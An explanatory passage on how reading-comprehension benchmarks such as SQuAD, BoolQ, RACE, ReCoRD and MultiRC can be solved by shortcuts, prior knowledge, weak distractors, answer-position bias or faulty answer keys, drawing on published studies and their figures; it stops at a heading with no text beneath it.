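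The main objection to relying on partial-input baselines is that a test can defeat them and still be solvable by a shortcut. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a code letter to the front of every sentence in the entailment dataset SNLI, where the first sentence of each pair is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. The letter A on the premise with B on the hypothesis always means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. Each letter occurs equally often with all three labels, so a model that sees only one sentence can't use its letter to do better than chance. A model that sees both can get every item right from the letters alone.

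Feng and colleagues also looked for patterns of this kind that occur naturally in SNLI, a real dataset. BERT scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% from both sentences. Adding only the premise's last noun raised the hypothesis-only score to 74.6%. In one item, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". The model that saw the extra word correctly answered "contradiction". A camera doesn't itself contradict crying, but SNLI's premises are photo captions, and children in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling at it.

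With the extra noun, a model solved 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. This confirms that some shortcuts appear only when a model sees both parts of an item, but the noun accounts for only a quarter of the score gap between the hypothesis alone and the full item. The rest of the gap is still unexplained.

### Shuffling and removing words

A finer method is to leave both question and passage in place but damage them in a controlled way. Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, listed 12 reading skills and paired each with a change that removes the information the skill depends on. To remove word order, for example, they shuffled the words. If a model answers an item correctly both before and after the change, the item doesn't require the skill. They trained BERT on the normal training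 items of ten datasets and tested it on the damaged versions. The results for four of them were:

| What BERT saw | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | HotpotQA (F1) | MultiRC (accuracy) | RACE (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal items | 91.5 | 63.6 | 78.0 | 68.8 |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 | 66.8 |
| No function words ("the", "of", "not") | 80.7 | 56.2 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 43.1 | 71.4 | 59.7 |
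| All words in the passage shuffled | 35.9 | 23.6 | 64.3 | 51.7 |
| Every word replaced by a code | 61.2 | 16.8 | 57.2 | 26.1 |

For the last row, Sugawara and colleagues trained and tested BERT on SQuAD items in which they had replaced every word in the passage and question with a code. The code showed only the word's part of speech and whether the same word occurred elsewhere in the item. One question was "To whom did the Virgin Mary allegedly appear in 1858 in Lourdes France?" BERT answered with the codes for three nouns in a row, which stood for "Saint Bernadette Soubirous", the correct answer. It could do this by matching the recurring codes for "Virgin", "Mary" and "appear" and returning what came next. A model can therefore reach an F1 of 61.2 on SQuAD without information about what any word means, even though neither partial-input baseline had revealed a problem with the test.

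Replacing the words with codes lowered scores much more on HotpotQA, mainly because of its distractor paragraphs. Without the distractors, BERT's F1 was 56.4 on coded items and 76.3 on normal ones.

On MultiRC, BERT got 61.7% of the answer options right with no passage. Sugawara and colleagues compare this with 50% for random guessing, but about 56% of the options are false, so the better comparison is the 56% scored by marking every option false. Adding the passage raised BERT's score by 16 points. About 10 of those points remained when the words within each sentence were shuffled, but fewer than three remained when words were shuffled across sentences. BERT apparently relied heavily on which words share a sentence, and much less on their order within it.

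A drop in score on damaged text doesn't prove that an item needs the skill, because the model saw nothing like that text in training. When Sugawara and colleagues also trained BERT on shuffled sentences, it recovered to 73.6% on MultiRC and to 82.4 on SQuAD. A small drop may not show that the skill is unnecessary, either. Removing personal pronouns lowered BERT's score on MultiRC by only 0.6 points, although many MultiRC questions require the reader to link two expressions for the same person. The gap left by a pronoun may be almost as good a hint as the pronoun itself.

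Sugawara and colleagues took 20 questions each from SQuAD and RACE that BERT had answered correctly and shuffled the words within each sentence of the text. They judged that a person could still justify the answer from the shuffled text for 70% of the SQuAD questions and 75% of the RACE questions, so those questions don't need exact grammar.

When Sugawara and colleagues shuffled whole passages in RACE, people could justify 30% of the answers, but BERT still got 75% right. One item asks what we can learn about a teacher who opens each class by praising his pupils individually. The researchers found the scrambled article unusable, yet BERT chose "He praises his students one by one." They suspect that it exploited patterns in the answer options.

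### A shortcut that models may not take

A high partial-input score does not show that a model given the complete item takes the same shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the situation to training a person on examples that make cheating possible. Someone who sees only part of each item has to cheat to do well, but someone who sees all of it may still learn to do the task properly.

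Researchers tested RoBERTa on entailment items that a simple model could label correctly, in most cases from one sentence alone. For each item, they kept that sentence and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, in which the girl walks an ox in a green field. In the new premise, an ox carries her through the Sahara, so the correct label becomes entailment. A model that judged by the hypothesis alone would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

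RoBERTa got most of the 600 edited items right. Its accuracy was 76% to 90% on five of the six kinds of label change in SNLI and about 75% on items from a related dataset. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Even so, RoBERTa clearly used the context much of the time, although it could have scored 70% on the original test from the hypothesis alone.

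According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of how well AI judges find errors in AI agents' work, a successful partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists, but not that models use it. To find out whether they do, researchers usually test them on new examples where the cue no longer works.

### When the model already has the answer

All of these baselines rely on patterns that a model has to learn from a dataset's training items. Today's language models can also use facts from the text they were trained on. Part of that text comes from Wikipedia, as do most of the passages in BoolQ, SQuAD and HotpotQA. A model that answers "Is Destin FL on the Gulf of Mexico?" without the passage has already learned the fact, rather than exploited a flaw in the item. A correct answer with the passage therefore doesn't show that the model read it.

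Larger models have learned more facts that let them answer without the passage. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares three sizes of a small open model on SQuAD questions, with and without a passage containing the answer. The passage made the smallest model 4.4 times as accurate, the middle one 3.2 times and the largest 2.6 times. The ratio fell with size because the larger models got more questions right without the passage.

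Removing the questions a model can answer without the passage is a simple remedy, but it works badly for yes/no questions. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, applied this filter to several models whose training text is public. Without the passage, the OLMo models among them correctly answered 2% to 6% of SQuAD questions and 36% to 61% of BoolQ questions. Always answering "yes" would score about as well on BoolQ, so the models probably got many of the removed BoolQ questions right by luck.

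The filter also affects how to read Wu and colleagues' main result. They used Wikipedia's edit histories to find later versions of each passage that still contained the answer, and measured how similar each was to the version in the model's training text. On BoolQ, one seven-billion-parameter OLMo model got 71.1% right when the two versions were most similar and 12.5% when they were least similar. People's accuracy did not consistently decline as similarity fell.

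The test kept only yes/no questions that the model had answered wrongly without the passage, so it would score close to zero if it ignored the passage and repeated its first answers. It scored 12.5%, far worse than guessing. This suggests that the model relied on the passage when the wording was familiar and fell back on its own answer when it was not.

Another remedy is to ask about events too recent for the model to have learned about. *OKBench* (2025) generates such questions automatically from news stories. People guessed only 10% of the answers correctly before reading the article. With the article, models above roughly three to four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, scored close to perfect. Models evidently don't need to know a fact already to find it stated in a short news story.

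### Passages that contradict what the model learned

Researchers can also test whether a model follows the passage when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. NQ-Swap takes passages from Natural Questions and replaces the answer with another name, date or number of the same type, which the model should then give as its answer. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Their average F1 was 76.0 on the original passages and 56.9 on the altered ones. In one item, the passage gives the year 1971, but the model answered 1922, which it had learned earlier. On FaithEval, a multiple-choice test whose passages support factually false answers, the six models averaged 63.6%.

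Lee and colleagues also tried a method that compares the model's word-by-word predictions with and without the passage and boosts the words that the passage makes more likely. This raised F1 on the altered passages to 62.4 but lowered it from 76.0 to 72.5 on the originals. The losses on ordinary passages were larger when the model already favoured the correct answer without the text. So memory probably contributed to the 76.0 by supporting the same answers as the passage, and weakening its influence lowered the score.

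However, reading failures explain only part of the 19-point gap. Suppose a passage about the 1969 moon landing names Marie Curie as the first person on the moon. A careful reader would notice the name and suspect a mistake. A model that answers "Neil Armstrong" would be marked wrong, even though it may have read the passage correctly. Prior knowledge can also interfere when a question explicitly asks the model to set it aside. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that models often used only their stored knowledge when they had to combine it with a new premise.

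Sugawara and colleagues had suggested using fictional texts, because the model can't have learned the answers and nothing in the text contradicts what it did learn. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) did this in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. Some could be answered from a stated fact, and others required arithmetic, reasoning about dates, or inference. They then made ten fictional versions of every article by replacing the names, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent, so that the numbers of dead and injured still added up to the total casualties and events stayed in order.

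| Model | Real articles | Fictional articles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3% | 76.9% |

All nine models that Tighidet and colleagues tested did worse on the fictional articles, by 1.3 to 5.3 points. Prior knowledge explains only a small part of these scores, but it matters more than the gap suggests for the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made 1.8 times as many errors on the fictional versions. On questions whose correct answer changed with the names and numbers, its score fell by 9.6 points if the question required inference and by 3.1 points if the article stated the answer outright. More reasoning before the answer didn't close the gap for GPT-OSS-20B, the only model for which they varied the amount of reasoning.

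The models rarely skipped the text to give the real-world answer. When a model got a reasoning question about a fictional article wrong, its answer matched the real fact only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Familiar names seem to make a text easier to reason about even when the model does read it, and Tighidet and colleagues don't know why. Some of the effect may come from invented names being unusual.

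As more of the names and numbers were replaced with fictional ones, accuracy fell until about half were fictional and then partly recovered. Texts that mixed real and invented facts were harder for the models than fully invented ones.

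## How do the wrong answer options change what a score means?

A system taking a multiple-choice test only has to rank the right answer above the wrong options, so the same question can be easy or hard depending on those options. In the earlier story about Ines, the question is "What did Ines bring home from the market?", and the correct option is "All her pears".

| Weak distractors | Strong distractors |
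|---|---|
| A live elephant | An empty box |
| The church tower | Half of her pears |
| A ticket to the moon | A jar of jam |

With the weak distractors, anyone can answer without reading the story, but with the strong ones they need to read it. The story mentions jam and says that rain "emptied" the square, so a system that matches words might choose "a jar of jam" or "an empty box". To rule out "half of her pears", the reader has to use the clue about the weight of the box.

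Distractors also affect how well a system can score without reading the passage. On four-option questions, such a system would be right 25% of the time only if all four options were plausible. If half the questions had distractors as implausible as the elephant and the rest had strong ones, it would score about 62.5%. In MultiRC, systems judge each option separately, so the options don't compete directly, but most multiple-choice tests have a single correct option.

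### Who writes the distractors

The largest set of wrong answer options written by professional test writers is in *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017), which contains 97,687 questions about 27,933 passages from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Teachers wrote the four options for each question to catch pupils who had misread the passage.

One passage is set in England when the recipient of a letter had to pay the postage. Alice hands a letter back to the mailman and says she doesn't have enough money. After a gentleman pays for her, she explains that she didn't need the letter, because her fiancé had put signs on the envelope to show that he was well and had found work. The question is why she handed the letter back. One distractor, "She had no money to pay the postage", is almost what she told the mailman. The correct option is that she already knew what the letter said.

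Crowd workers labelled 500 RACE questions by the reasoning they require. Of these, 59.2% required inference from one or more sentences, compared with 20.5% for SQuAD and 21% for CNN. Other researchers had labelled those two datasets, so the comparison is rough. Lai and colleagues argue that earlier large datasets took their candidate answers from the passage, which let systems solve many questions by searching for words.

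Wrong options taken from the passage, like those in ReCoRD and the Children's Book Test, stop a system from choosing an answer just because the passage mentions it. But a program picks these options without checking whether they make sense in the gap, so some are easy to rule out.

Crowd workers can arrange the same people into more confusing options. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues, 2022) includes a story about a surprise party, with a question about who was invited and by whom. The options combine Tony, his parents, his friends and his friends' parents in four different ways, so recognising the names doesn't help. The researchers had tested applicants by having them write two questions each, judged partly on whether the distractors could fool someone who hadn't read carefully. Only about the top half went on to the main task.

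### Counting the options that remain

Partial-input baselines give one score for a whole test. Test makers also need to know which items are at fault, and Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, propose a way to find them:

1. Train a system on multiple-choice questions with the passages left out. Liusie and colleagues used ELECTRA, a language model similar in size to the largest versions of BERT, and trained it on RACE++, which adds college-level questions to RACE.
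2. Show it the question and options of a new item. It scores each option and turns the four scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. Rescale the probabilities so that, on average, the system's confidence matches its accuracy.
4. Calculate the entropy, a measure of uncertainty: `H = −Σ p × log₂ p`, where p is the probability of each option.
5. Calculate the effective number of options, `N = 2^H`, which ranges from 1 to 4.
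6. Flag the items with a low N, because the system has nearly settled on an answer without the passage.

Suppose the system gives "an empty box" a probability of 0.5, "all her pears" and "half of her pears" 0.25 each, and "a jar of jam" 0. The base-2 logarithms of 0.5 and 0.25 are −1 and −2, so H is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, and N is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The system has ruled out one option and leans towards another, but it is far from certain. If it had no idea, it would give each option 0.25, so H would be 2 and N would be 4. With the elephant, the tower and the ticket as the wrong options, it might give the pears 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, which makes N about 1.2.

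Liusie and colleagues trained and tested ELECTRA on three datasets with different parts of the items removed. One of them, ReClor, contains logical reasoning questions, mostly from graduate and law school admission exams. The table shows accuracy, and random guessing would score 25%.

| What the system saw | RACE++ | Cosmos QA | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 41.8% | 57.4% | 49.0% |
| Question and options | 57.3% | 68.5% | 51.8% |
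| Passage and options | 68.2% | 79.0% | 68.4% |
| Everything | 85.0% | 84.5% | 69.8% |

On ReClor, a system that already had the passage and options gained only 1.4 points from seeing the question.

The system's scores on unfamiliar datasets help to separate general knowledge from patterns in the options. After training on RACE++ questions and options, it scored 54.0% on Cosmos QA; much of what it used was therefore general knowledge. After training on RACE++ options alone, it scored 21.4% on Cosmos QA, which is below chance, so the patterns it had found were specific to RACE++. The Cosmos QA options have different patterns, which allowed a system trained on them to score 57.4%.

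Three graduate students then answered RACE++ items without the passages. They got 92% of the 100 lowest-entropy items right and 32% of the 100 highest-entropy items, compared with 99% and 24% for the system. So the method finds questions that people can also answer without reading the passage. One is "Make-A-Wish is a charity to help ____", with the options "sick children", "serious officers", "famous actors" and "popular singers". Another asks which word is closest in meaning to "scorched". That is a fair question in an English exam, which is partly meant to test vocabulary, but it doesn't test whether a machine has understood a passage.

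A low N shows only that the system is confident. If a passage contradicts general knowledge, the system may be sure of a wrong answer, and the item is then a good test of reading. Liusie and colleagues also measure how much the passage helps, by subtracting a full system's entropy from the passage-free system's. The passage raised the students' accuracy by about 70 points on the 50 items with the largest difference, and by less than 25 points on the 50 with the smallest. The difference was negative for a few items, on which the passage-free system did badly because the passage conflicted with what it had learned.

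A question may require the passage but very little of it. In *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) gave a system trained on RACE++ different shares of each passage. On the reading tests, accuracy rose fairly steadily with the share, so the useful information was spread through the passages. But for 200 speeches on controversial topics, where the question was whether the speaker was for or against, the start of the speech was almost as useful as the whole input. A system without the speech could only guess, while one given the first fifth of the transcript scored 64.5%, and one given as much of the speech as the model could take scored 65.0%.

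### Do harder passages make harder questions?

Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues expected harder passages to produce harder multiple-choice questions. To test this, they collected 620 questions for each of seven sources: children's stories, older fiction, magazine articles, school exams, graduate-level exams, and Wikipedia articles on science and on the arts. Workers wrote half of the questions while trying to fool a model. The researchers measured difficulty as people's accuracy minus the average accuracy of eight models.

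On the questions people agreed on most, the gap was largest for the children's stories, at 21.1 points, compared with 14.8 for the graduate-level exams and 11.0 for the magazine articles. Passage length had almost no correlation with difficulty (0.01). A standard measure of how hard a text is to read had a correlation of −0.08, which is statistically detectable but tiny, and in the opposite direction from the one expected. The trends were similar when the researchers used people's accuracy alone as the measure.

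Writers can evidently ask hard questions about simple texts. The kind of reasoning a question required mattered more to its difficulty. Sugawara and colleagues labelled 980 questions and found that those about numbers, logic, or place and time were more common among the hard ones. The kind of reasoning also varied with the source. Technical texts tended to produce questions about logic, stories produced questions about where and when things happened, and opinionated texts produced questions about the author's attitude or the passage as a whole. Choosing varied passages therefore makes the questions more varied but not more difficult.

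The answers to these questions were also hard to guess when the researchers removed the passage or the question text, unlike the answers in RACE++. The workers' training probably helped, since their instructions included questions answerable without the passage as examples of what not to write.

### Distractors inside the passage

Span questions have no list of options, but other stretches of the passage act as the wrong options. In the first version of SQuAD, every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a system could return whatever looked most closely related to the question without checking that the paragraph supported it.

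*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which removed the guarantee that the paragraph contains the answer by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions. Crowd workers wrote these questions about things the paragraph mentions, and made sure the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, but the name of the 1940 law is a plausible wrong answer.

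The best system in their comparison had an F1 of 85.8 on the original SQuAD and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, while people scored 91.2 and 89.5. A system that never answers would score 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0, because nearly half the test questions are unanswerable, so the best system was only about 17 points better. When people or systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible answer the crowd worker had marked. Unanswerable questions made by programs were much easier. On tests built with them, the best system had an F1 of 83.0 or 89.6, depending on the method, compared with 67.6 on the development items of SQuAD 2.0.

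Systems soon learned other ways to recognise the unanswerable questions. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found that 85% of the training questions containing "n't" were unanswerable, as were 89% of those containing "never". Workers had often written impossible questions by negating possible ones. When Sen and Saffari negated the test questions, BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 almost never gave the original answer, while the same model trained on Natural Questions usually did. The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 could have understood the negation, or it could have learned to decline whenever it saw a negative.

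Such words explain only part of the high scores. According to *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, a model that saw only the question could tell answerable from unanswerable ones 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger model that also saw the paragraph was right 94% of the time. On Natural Questions, where searchers weren't trying to write impossible questions, the best model was right 82.5% of the time. A real query may be vague or only partly answered by the page, which is harder to recognise than a swapped name.

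Even a score of 94% doesn't show that a model checks the whole paragraph. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, suspected that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 judge only from the sentence most similar to the question. They added to each paragraph a sentence that repeated the question's words but inserted "not". Each paragraph still contained the original answer, but three models switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 38% to 45% of the questions.

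### Distractors written by language models

Test makers increasingly have language models write the wrong options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that this seems to make questions easier to answer from the options alone. Tests with many options can have the same weakness. On MMMU Pro, a test with ten options for each question about an image, a system was right 51% of the time without seeing the image or the question.

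A correct guess from the options alone isn't always a sign of a bad item. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of an item with the options "Styrofoam plates", "motor oil", "medicine" and "soda can". A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. To distinguish these cases, BenchMarker has three strong models answer from the options and guess the question, and it flags the item only if they choose correctly but guess the wrong question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models given only the options and likewise found both crude shortcuts and more legitimate strategies.

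How people write the answer options matters more than the subject of the test. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested several models on legal questions and found that the options in the four-option part of LEXam, a set of law exams, gave nothing away about the answer when shown without the question. It attributes this to how the options are written, not to their legal subject.

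Making distractors more plausible raises the risk that one of them is also correct. "A box of fruit" would be a tempting distractor for the question about Ines, and it would also be a correct answer. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models write more plausible distractors when they first reason about the mistakes a person might make. But it scored the distractors mainly by how many words they share with the original ones, which can't show whether a new distractor is also correct.

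Testing the options on people is the most reliable check, but it is expensive. Some researchers test distractors on question-answering models instead. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) points out that this assumes machines behave like learners. The evidence for that assumption is weak. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared models' choices with students' choices on 502 reading items. The models identified the distractor that attracted the most students 53.9% of the time, compared with 34.9% for random choice.

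Tests of model-written questions on students have given encouraging but limited results. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), a large field study not confined to reading, found that AI-written questions were easier than those from standardised tests but separated strong students from weak ones about as well. *Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation* (2025) had a model write easy or hard wrong options on request, but it relied largely on GPT-4o to judge their difficulty, and its human check involved five adult learners and 50 questions.

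Most tests ignore which wrong option a system chose. A system that confuses Alice's excuse with her reason has understood more of the story than one that thinks she didn't know whose letter it was, but both get zero. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 189 language models to 31,554 items from 14 tests, and found that a statistical model could predict a system's other answers better when it used the system's choices of wrong options.

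### Where the correct option goes

Even good distractors can fail if the correct option is usually in the same place. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten models write reading questions about 30 BBC News articles, 16 per article. All ten put the correct option in some positions more often than others. In this and two other question-writing tasks, Qwen and DeepSeek models tended to put it at B, Gemini models put it more often at B and C, and almost every model underused D.

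Tang and colleagues measure the imbalance by adding up how far each position's share of the correct answers is from 25%. Half of that total is the share of questions whose correct option would have to move to make the positions even. For the reading questions, it ranged from 10% for a small Mistral model to about 45% for one of the Qwen models. If half the correct answers in a test were at B, a program that always chose B would score 50%.

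Models also favour some answer positions over others, so a model can gain or lose points depending on how often the test puts the correct answer in the positions that model favours. Changing the option labels may not remove this bias. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* found that models avoided the first option just as much when digits or Cyrillic letters replaced the usual labels.

Asking the question-writing model to balance the positions made them more even. It almost removed the imbalance for DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro on the reading questions, but smaller models often failed to follow the instruction. A program can shuffle the options afterwards whether or not the model followed the instruction, but it must not move any option that refers to others by letter, such as "both A and B".

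## How reliable are the answer keys and the human scores?

A system can read a passage correctly and still lose the point if the answer key is wrong or the question has no single right answer. These flaws lower the human score too.

Three of BoolQ's creators checked its answer key by labelling 110 randomly chosen items themselves and discussing any disagreements until they had one answer for each. Clark and colleagues report that the original answers matched these on 90% of the items. Five of the eleven mismatches were errors in which the annotator had misunderstood the passage, and the other six were ambiguous or debatable. Clark and colleagues considered this agreement high enough to use a single annotator's answer for each item, which let them collect a larger dataset.

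### The highest score a perfect reader could get

Five wrong answers in 110 is 4.5%. If the same share of the whole key is wrong, a reader who never makes a mistake will score about 95.5%. Another 5.5% of the items are debatable. If the reader's answers differ from the key on half of those, the score falls to about 93%, and if they differ on all of them, it falls to 90%.

A sample of 110 items gives only a rough estimate. The usual 95% margin of error for the 90% agreement is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 110), or about 6 points, so agreement over the whole dataset could plausibly be from 84% to 96%. Finding five outright errors in 110 items is compatible with a true error rate of about 2% to 10%, which puts the ceiling between 90% and 98% even before counting the debatable items.

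Wrong keys also squeeze the scale. On a yes/no item, a system that misreads the passage earns the point if the key is wrong as well. Let t be the share of items that the system really gets right and e the share of wrong keys. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated,

`score = t × (1 − e) + (1 − t) × e`

With e at 4.5%, a perfect reader scores 95.5% and a coin toss still scores 50%. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) lists the five best systems on the SuperGLUE leaderboard at the time. The highest BoolQ score among them is 92.4%, which by the formula means that system answered about 97% of the items correctly.

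The condition about unrelated mistakes may not hold, though. A model trained on BoolQ learns from 9,400 answers given by the same kind of annotators. If it picks up some of their habitual misreadings, it will agree with wrong keys more often than it would by chance, and its score will overstate how well it reads.

According to *Jais 3* (2026), a paper describing an Arabic language model, wrong answer keys also limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU, a large Arabic multiple-choice test, to about 96%.

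### What the human scores measure

The human scores for BoolQ, ReCoRD and MultiRC come from four quite different procedures.

| Score | Whose answers | Compared with | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, 90% | The annotators who made the key, one per item | Labels that three of the dataset's makers agreed on | 110 |
| BoolQ, 89.0% | Majority of five selected crowd workers | The answer key | 100 |
| ReCoRD, 91.3% exact match | One crowd worker per item | The answer key, which two earlier workers had already matched | 10,000 |
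| MultiRC, 81.8 F1 and 51.9% exact match | Four native speakers, combined | The answer key | Test questions |

BoolQ's 90% human score comes from the relabelling check, which measured how often the published key agreed with three researchers' answers. The researchers would also have scored 90% against the key, so the figure already includes the points they would have lost to its flaws.

The 89% comes from SuperGLUE. Wang and colleagues had crowd workers practise on up to 30 development items, where they could check their answers against the key. Only workers who completed at least five and did at least as well as the median worker went on to the real task. Five of them answered each of 100 test items, and the majority answer counted. The 89% is therefore the score of a selected panel, which will usually do better than its average member. It also rests on 3% of the test items, as Declerck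 and colleagues point out, while systems answer all 3,245. The margin of error is again about 6 points, and the leaderboard's five best systems all score within it, at 90.5% to 92.4%, so their BoolQ scores don't show whether they read better than people.

ReCoRD's 91.3% comes from a far larger sample, but a heavily selected one, because two workers had already answered every item in it correctly before Zhang and colleagues gave it to a third. The first workers matched the key on only about half of the items they saw. The second workers were right on 91% of the items that remained, and the third workers did just as well. If carelessness had been the main reason for the low first rate, the second workers would have been careless about as often, so the main reason was probably the items themselves. The figures fit a simple mixture in which people get about 55% of the items right nine times in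 ten and almost never match the key on the other 45% (0.55 × 0.91 ≈ 0.50). The 91% therefore measures how often a crowd worker, paid about $3.60 an hour, succeeds on a question that other people have already shown to be answerable. It is a poor guide to how well people answer the unfiltered questions that a program makes from news stories.

Even after this selection, some items have no clear answer. Zhang and colleagues found that when people failed, they had usually narrowed the names down but couldn't find a unique answer, and in many cases two names fitted equally well. In one item that the researchers class as ambiguous, the head of the Australian company Wesfarmers suggests that its rival Aldi may not be paying a fair share of tax. The statement to complete is that ____'s average corporate tax rate was almost 31%. The key has "Aldi", but the figure could just as well be for Wesfarmers.

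The researchers' sample suggested that about 6 items in 100 are ambiguous. At that rate, a perfect reader who had to guess between two names on each ambiguous item would lose about three points, while a model that had seen the original news stories in training might lose none.

### Why people do so badly on MultiRC

MultiRC's human scores look poor next to the other two, and the published figures differ. The abstract of the paper by Khashabi and colleagues gives an F1 of 86.4, but the abstract in the publisher's online archive gives 88.1. The 86.4 is for the development questions and averages precision and recall across questions before combining them. A third figure, 81.8, is for the test questions and uses the pooled F1 that SuperGLUE reports.

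People's exact match of 51.9% seems even worse than their F1 of 81.8 because a few wrong judgments lower exact match steeply, for people as well as for systems. If people wrongly accepted about as many options as they wrongly rejected, that F1 means they judged roughly 84% of the options correctly. If their mistakes had fallen at random, they would have got every option right on only 39% of questions (0.84 to the power 5.44, where 5.44 is the average number of options). They did so on 52%, so their mistakes were concentrated in certain questions.

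Hard questions and questions with faulty keys would both produce such bunching. Declerck and colleagues found several faulty keys by hand. One question asks how old the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt was when he died, and the paragraph gives his age as 81. The key marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as true, and "81" and "80" as false. Another question asks what changes the motion of a moving object, and the key marks "Mass of the object" as true but "The object's mass" as false. A reader who judges equivalent answers the same way cannot earn the exact-match point on either question.

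A third question asks in what year the psychologist Albert Bandura won an award that he received at 82. The key accepts 2002, which is the year of an unrelated survey, and 2007, which Declerck and colleagues reach by adding 82 to his birth year. Even 2007 may be wrong. Bandura was born in December 1925, so he was 82 for only the last few weeks of 2007 but for most of 2008.

For some questions, the answer key follows a convention that readers have to guess. One MultiRC question asks which two people the characters in a thriller are planning to murder, and the key counts each victim's name alone as correct, as well as the pair. A reader who takes "two" literally will reject the single names and lose the point. Declerck and colleagues describe such cases as very frequent. A model can learn the convention from the 5,100 training questions, which may partly explain why the leaderboard's best systems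 reached an F1 of 88 to 90 while people scored 82.

Errors in the answer key lower exact match far more than F1. In an early pilot, Khashabi and colleagues agreed with their crowd workers on 98% of judgments about answer options. If the other 2% were errors in the key and fell at random, a perfect reader's F1 would still be about 98. But about one question in ten would have at least one mislabeled option, so the reader's exact match could not exceed about 90%.

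### Questions on which careful readers differ

Declerck and colleagues also list BoolQ items that they consider wrong or misleading. The clearest error is "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel". The passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the answer key gives "yes".

Their objection to "can a red back spider bite kill you" is weaker. They see no evidence in the passage for the key's "yes", but the passage says that nobody has died directly from a redback bite since an antivenom arrived in 1956, which strongly suggests that people had died before then. BoolQ is supposed to test this kind of implicit inference. Careful readers can disagree about whether the inference is strong enough, so neither the annotator's answer nor the critics' objection settles the question.

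Other items are unclear because the question leaves something out. The passage for "are you allowed to have your phone in prison" covers what happens in most prisons, so the answer depends on the prison. Another question is "is there a difference between doves and pigeons". According to its passage, scientists tend to use "dove" for smaller species and "pigeon" for larger ones, but not consistently. Readers may agree on these facts and still disagree about whether they count as a difference.

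More attentive annotators would still disagree on some items. Declerck and colleagues took an item from another SuperGLUE test and asked 25 people at a language technology conference whether "line" has the same meaning in "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line". Fourteen answered no and eleven answered yes, which is the answer in the key.

A single key is right for the shower gel question, since the passage settles it and the key only needs correcting. For the prison question, it forces a choice that the passage doesn't support. Test makers have several ways out, each with a cost:

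- They can lay down a rule in advance, for example that "in most prisons" counts as a "no". This makes the key consistent, but part of the score then measures whether a system has learned the rule.
- They can remove items on which people disagree. Declerck and colleagues describe a study of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, that kept only the items on which all five annotators agreed. The gap between people and systems widened by more than three points on average, and on some tasks the systems did worse than on the full test. That suggests that systems had been earning points on unclear items by matching quirks of the key. But removing these items would also remove sound ones that depend on a subtle inference, such as the one about the redback.
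- They can collect many answers to each item and give credit according to how people's answers divide. Declerck and colleagues favour evaluation against several groups of annotators. BoolQ can't support this without new labelling, because it has one answer per item.

Removing unclear items is the most practical choice when the aim is to test reading, as long as the test makers publish them so that others can check whether they really were unclear.

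### How researchers now look for wrong keys

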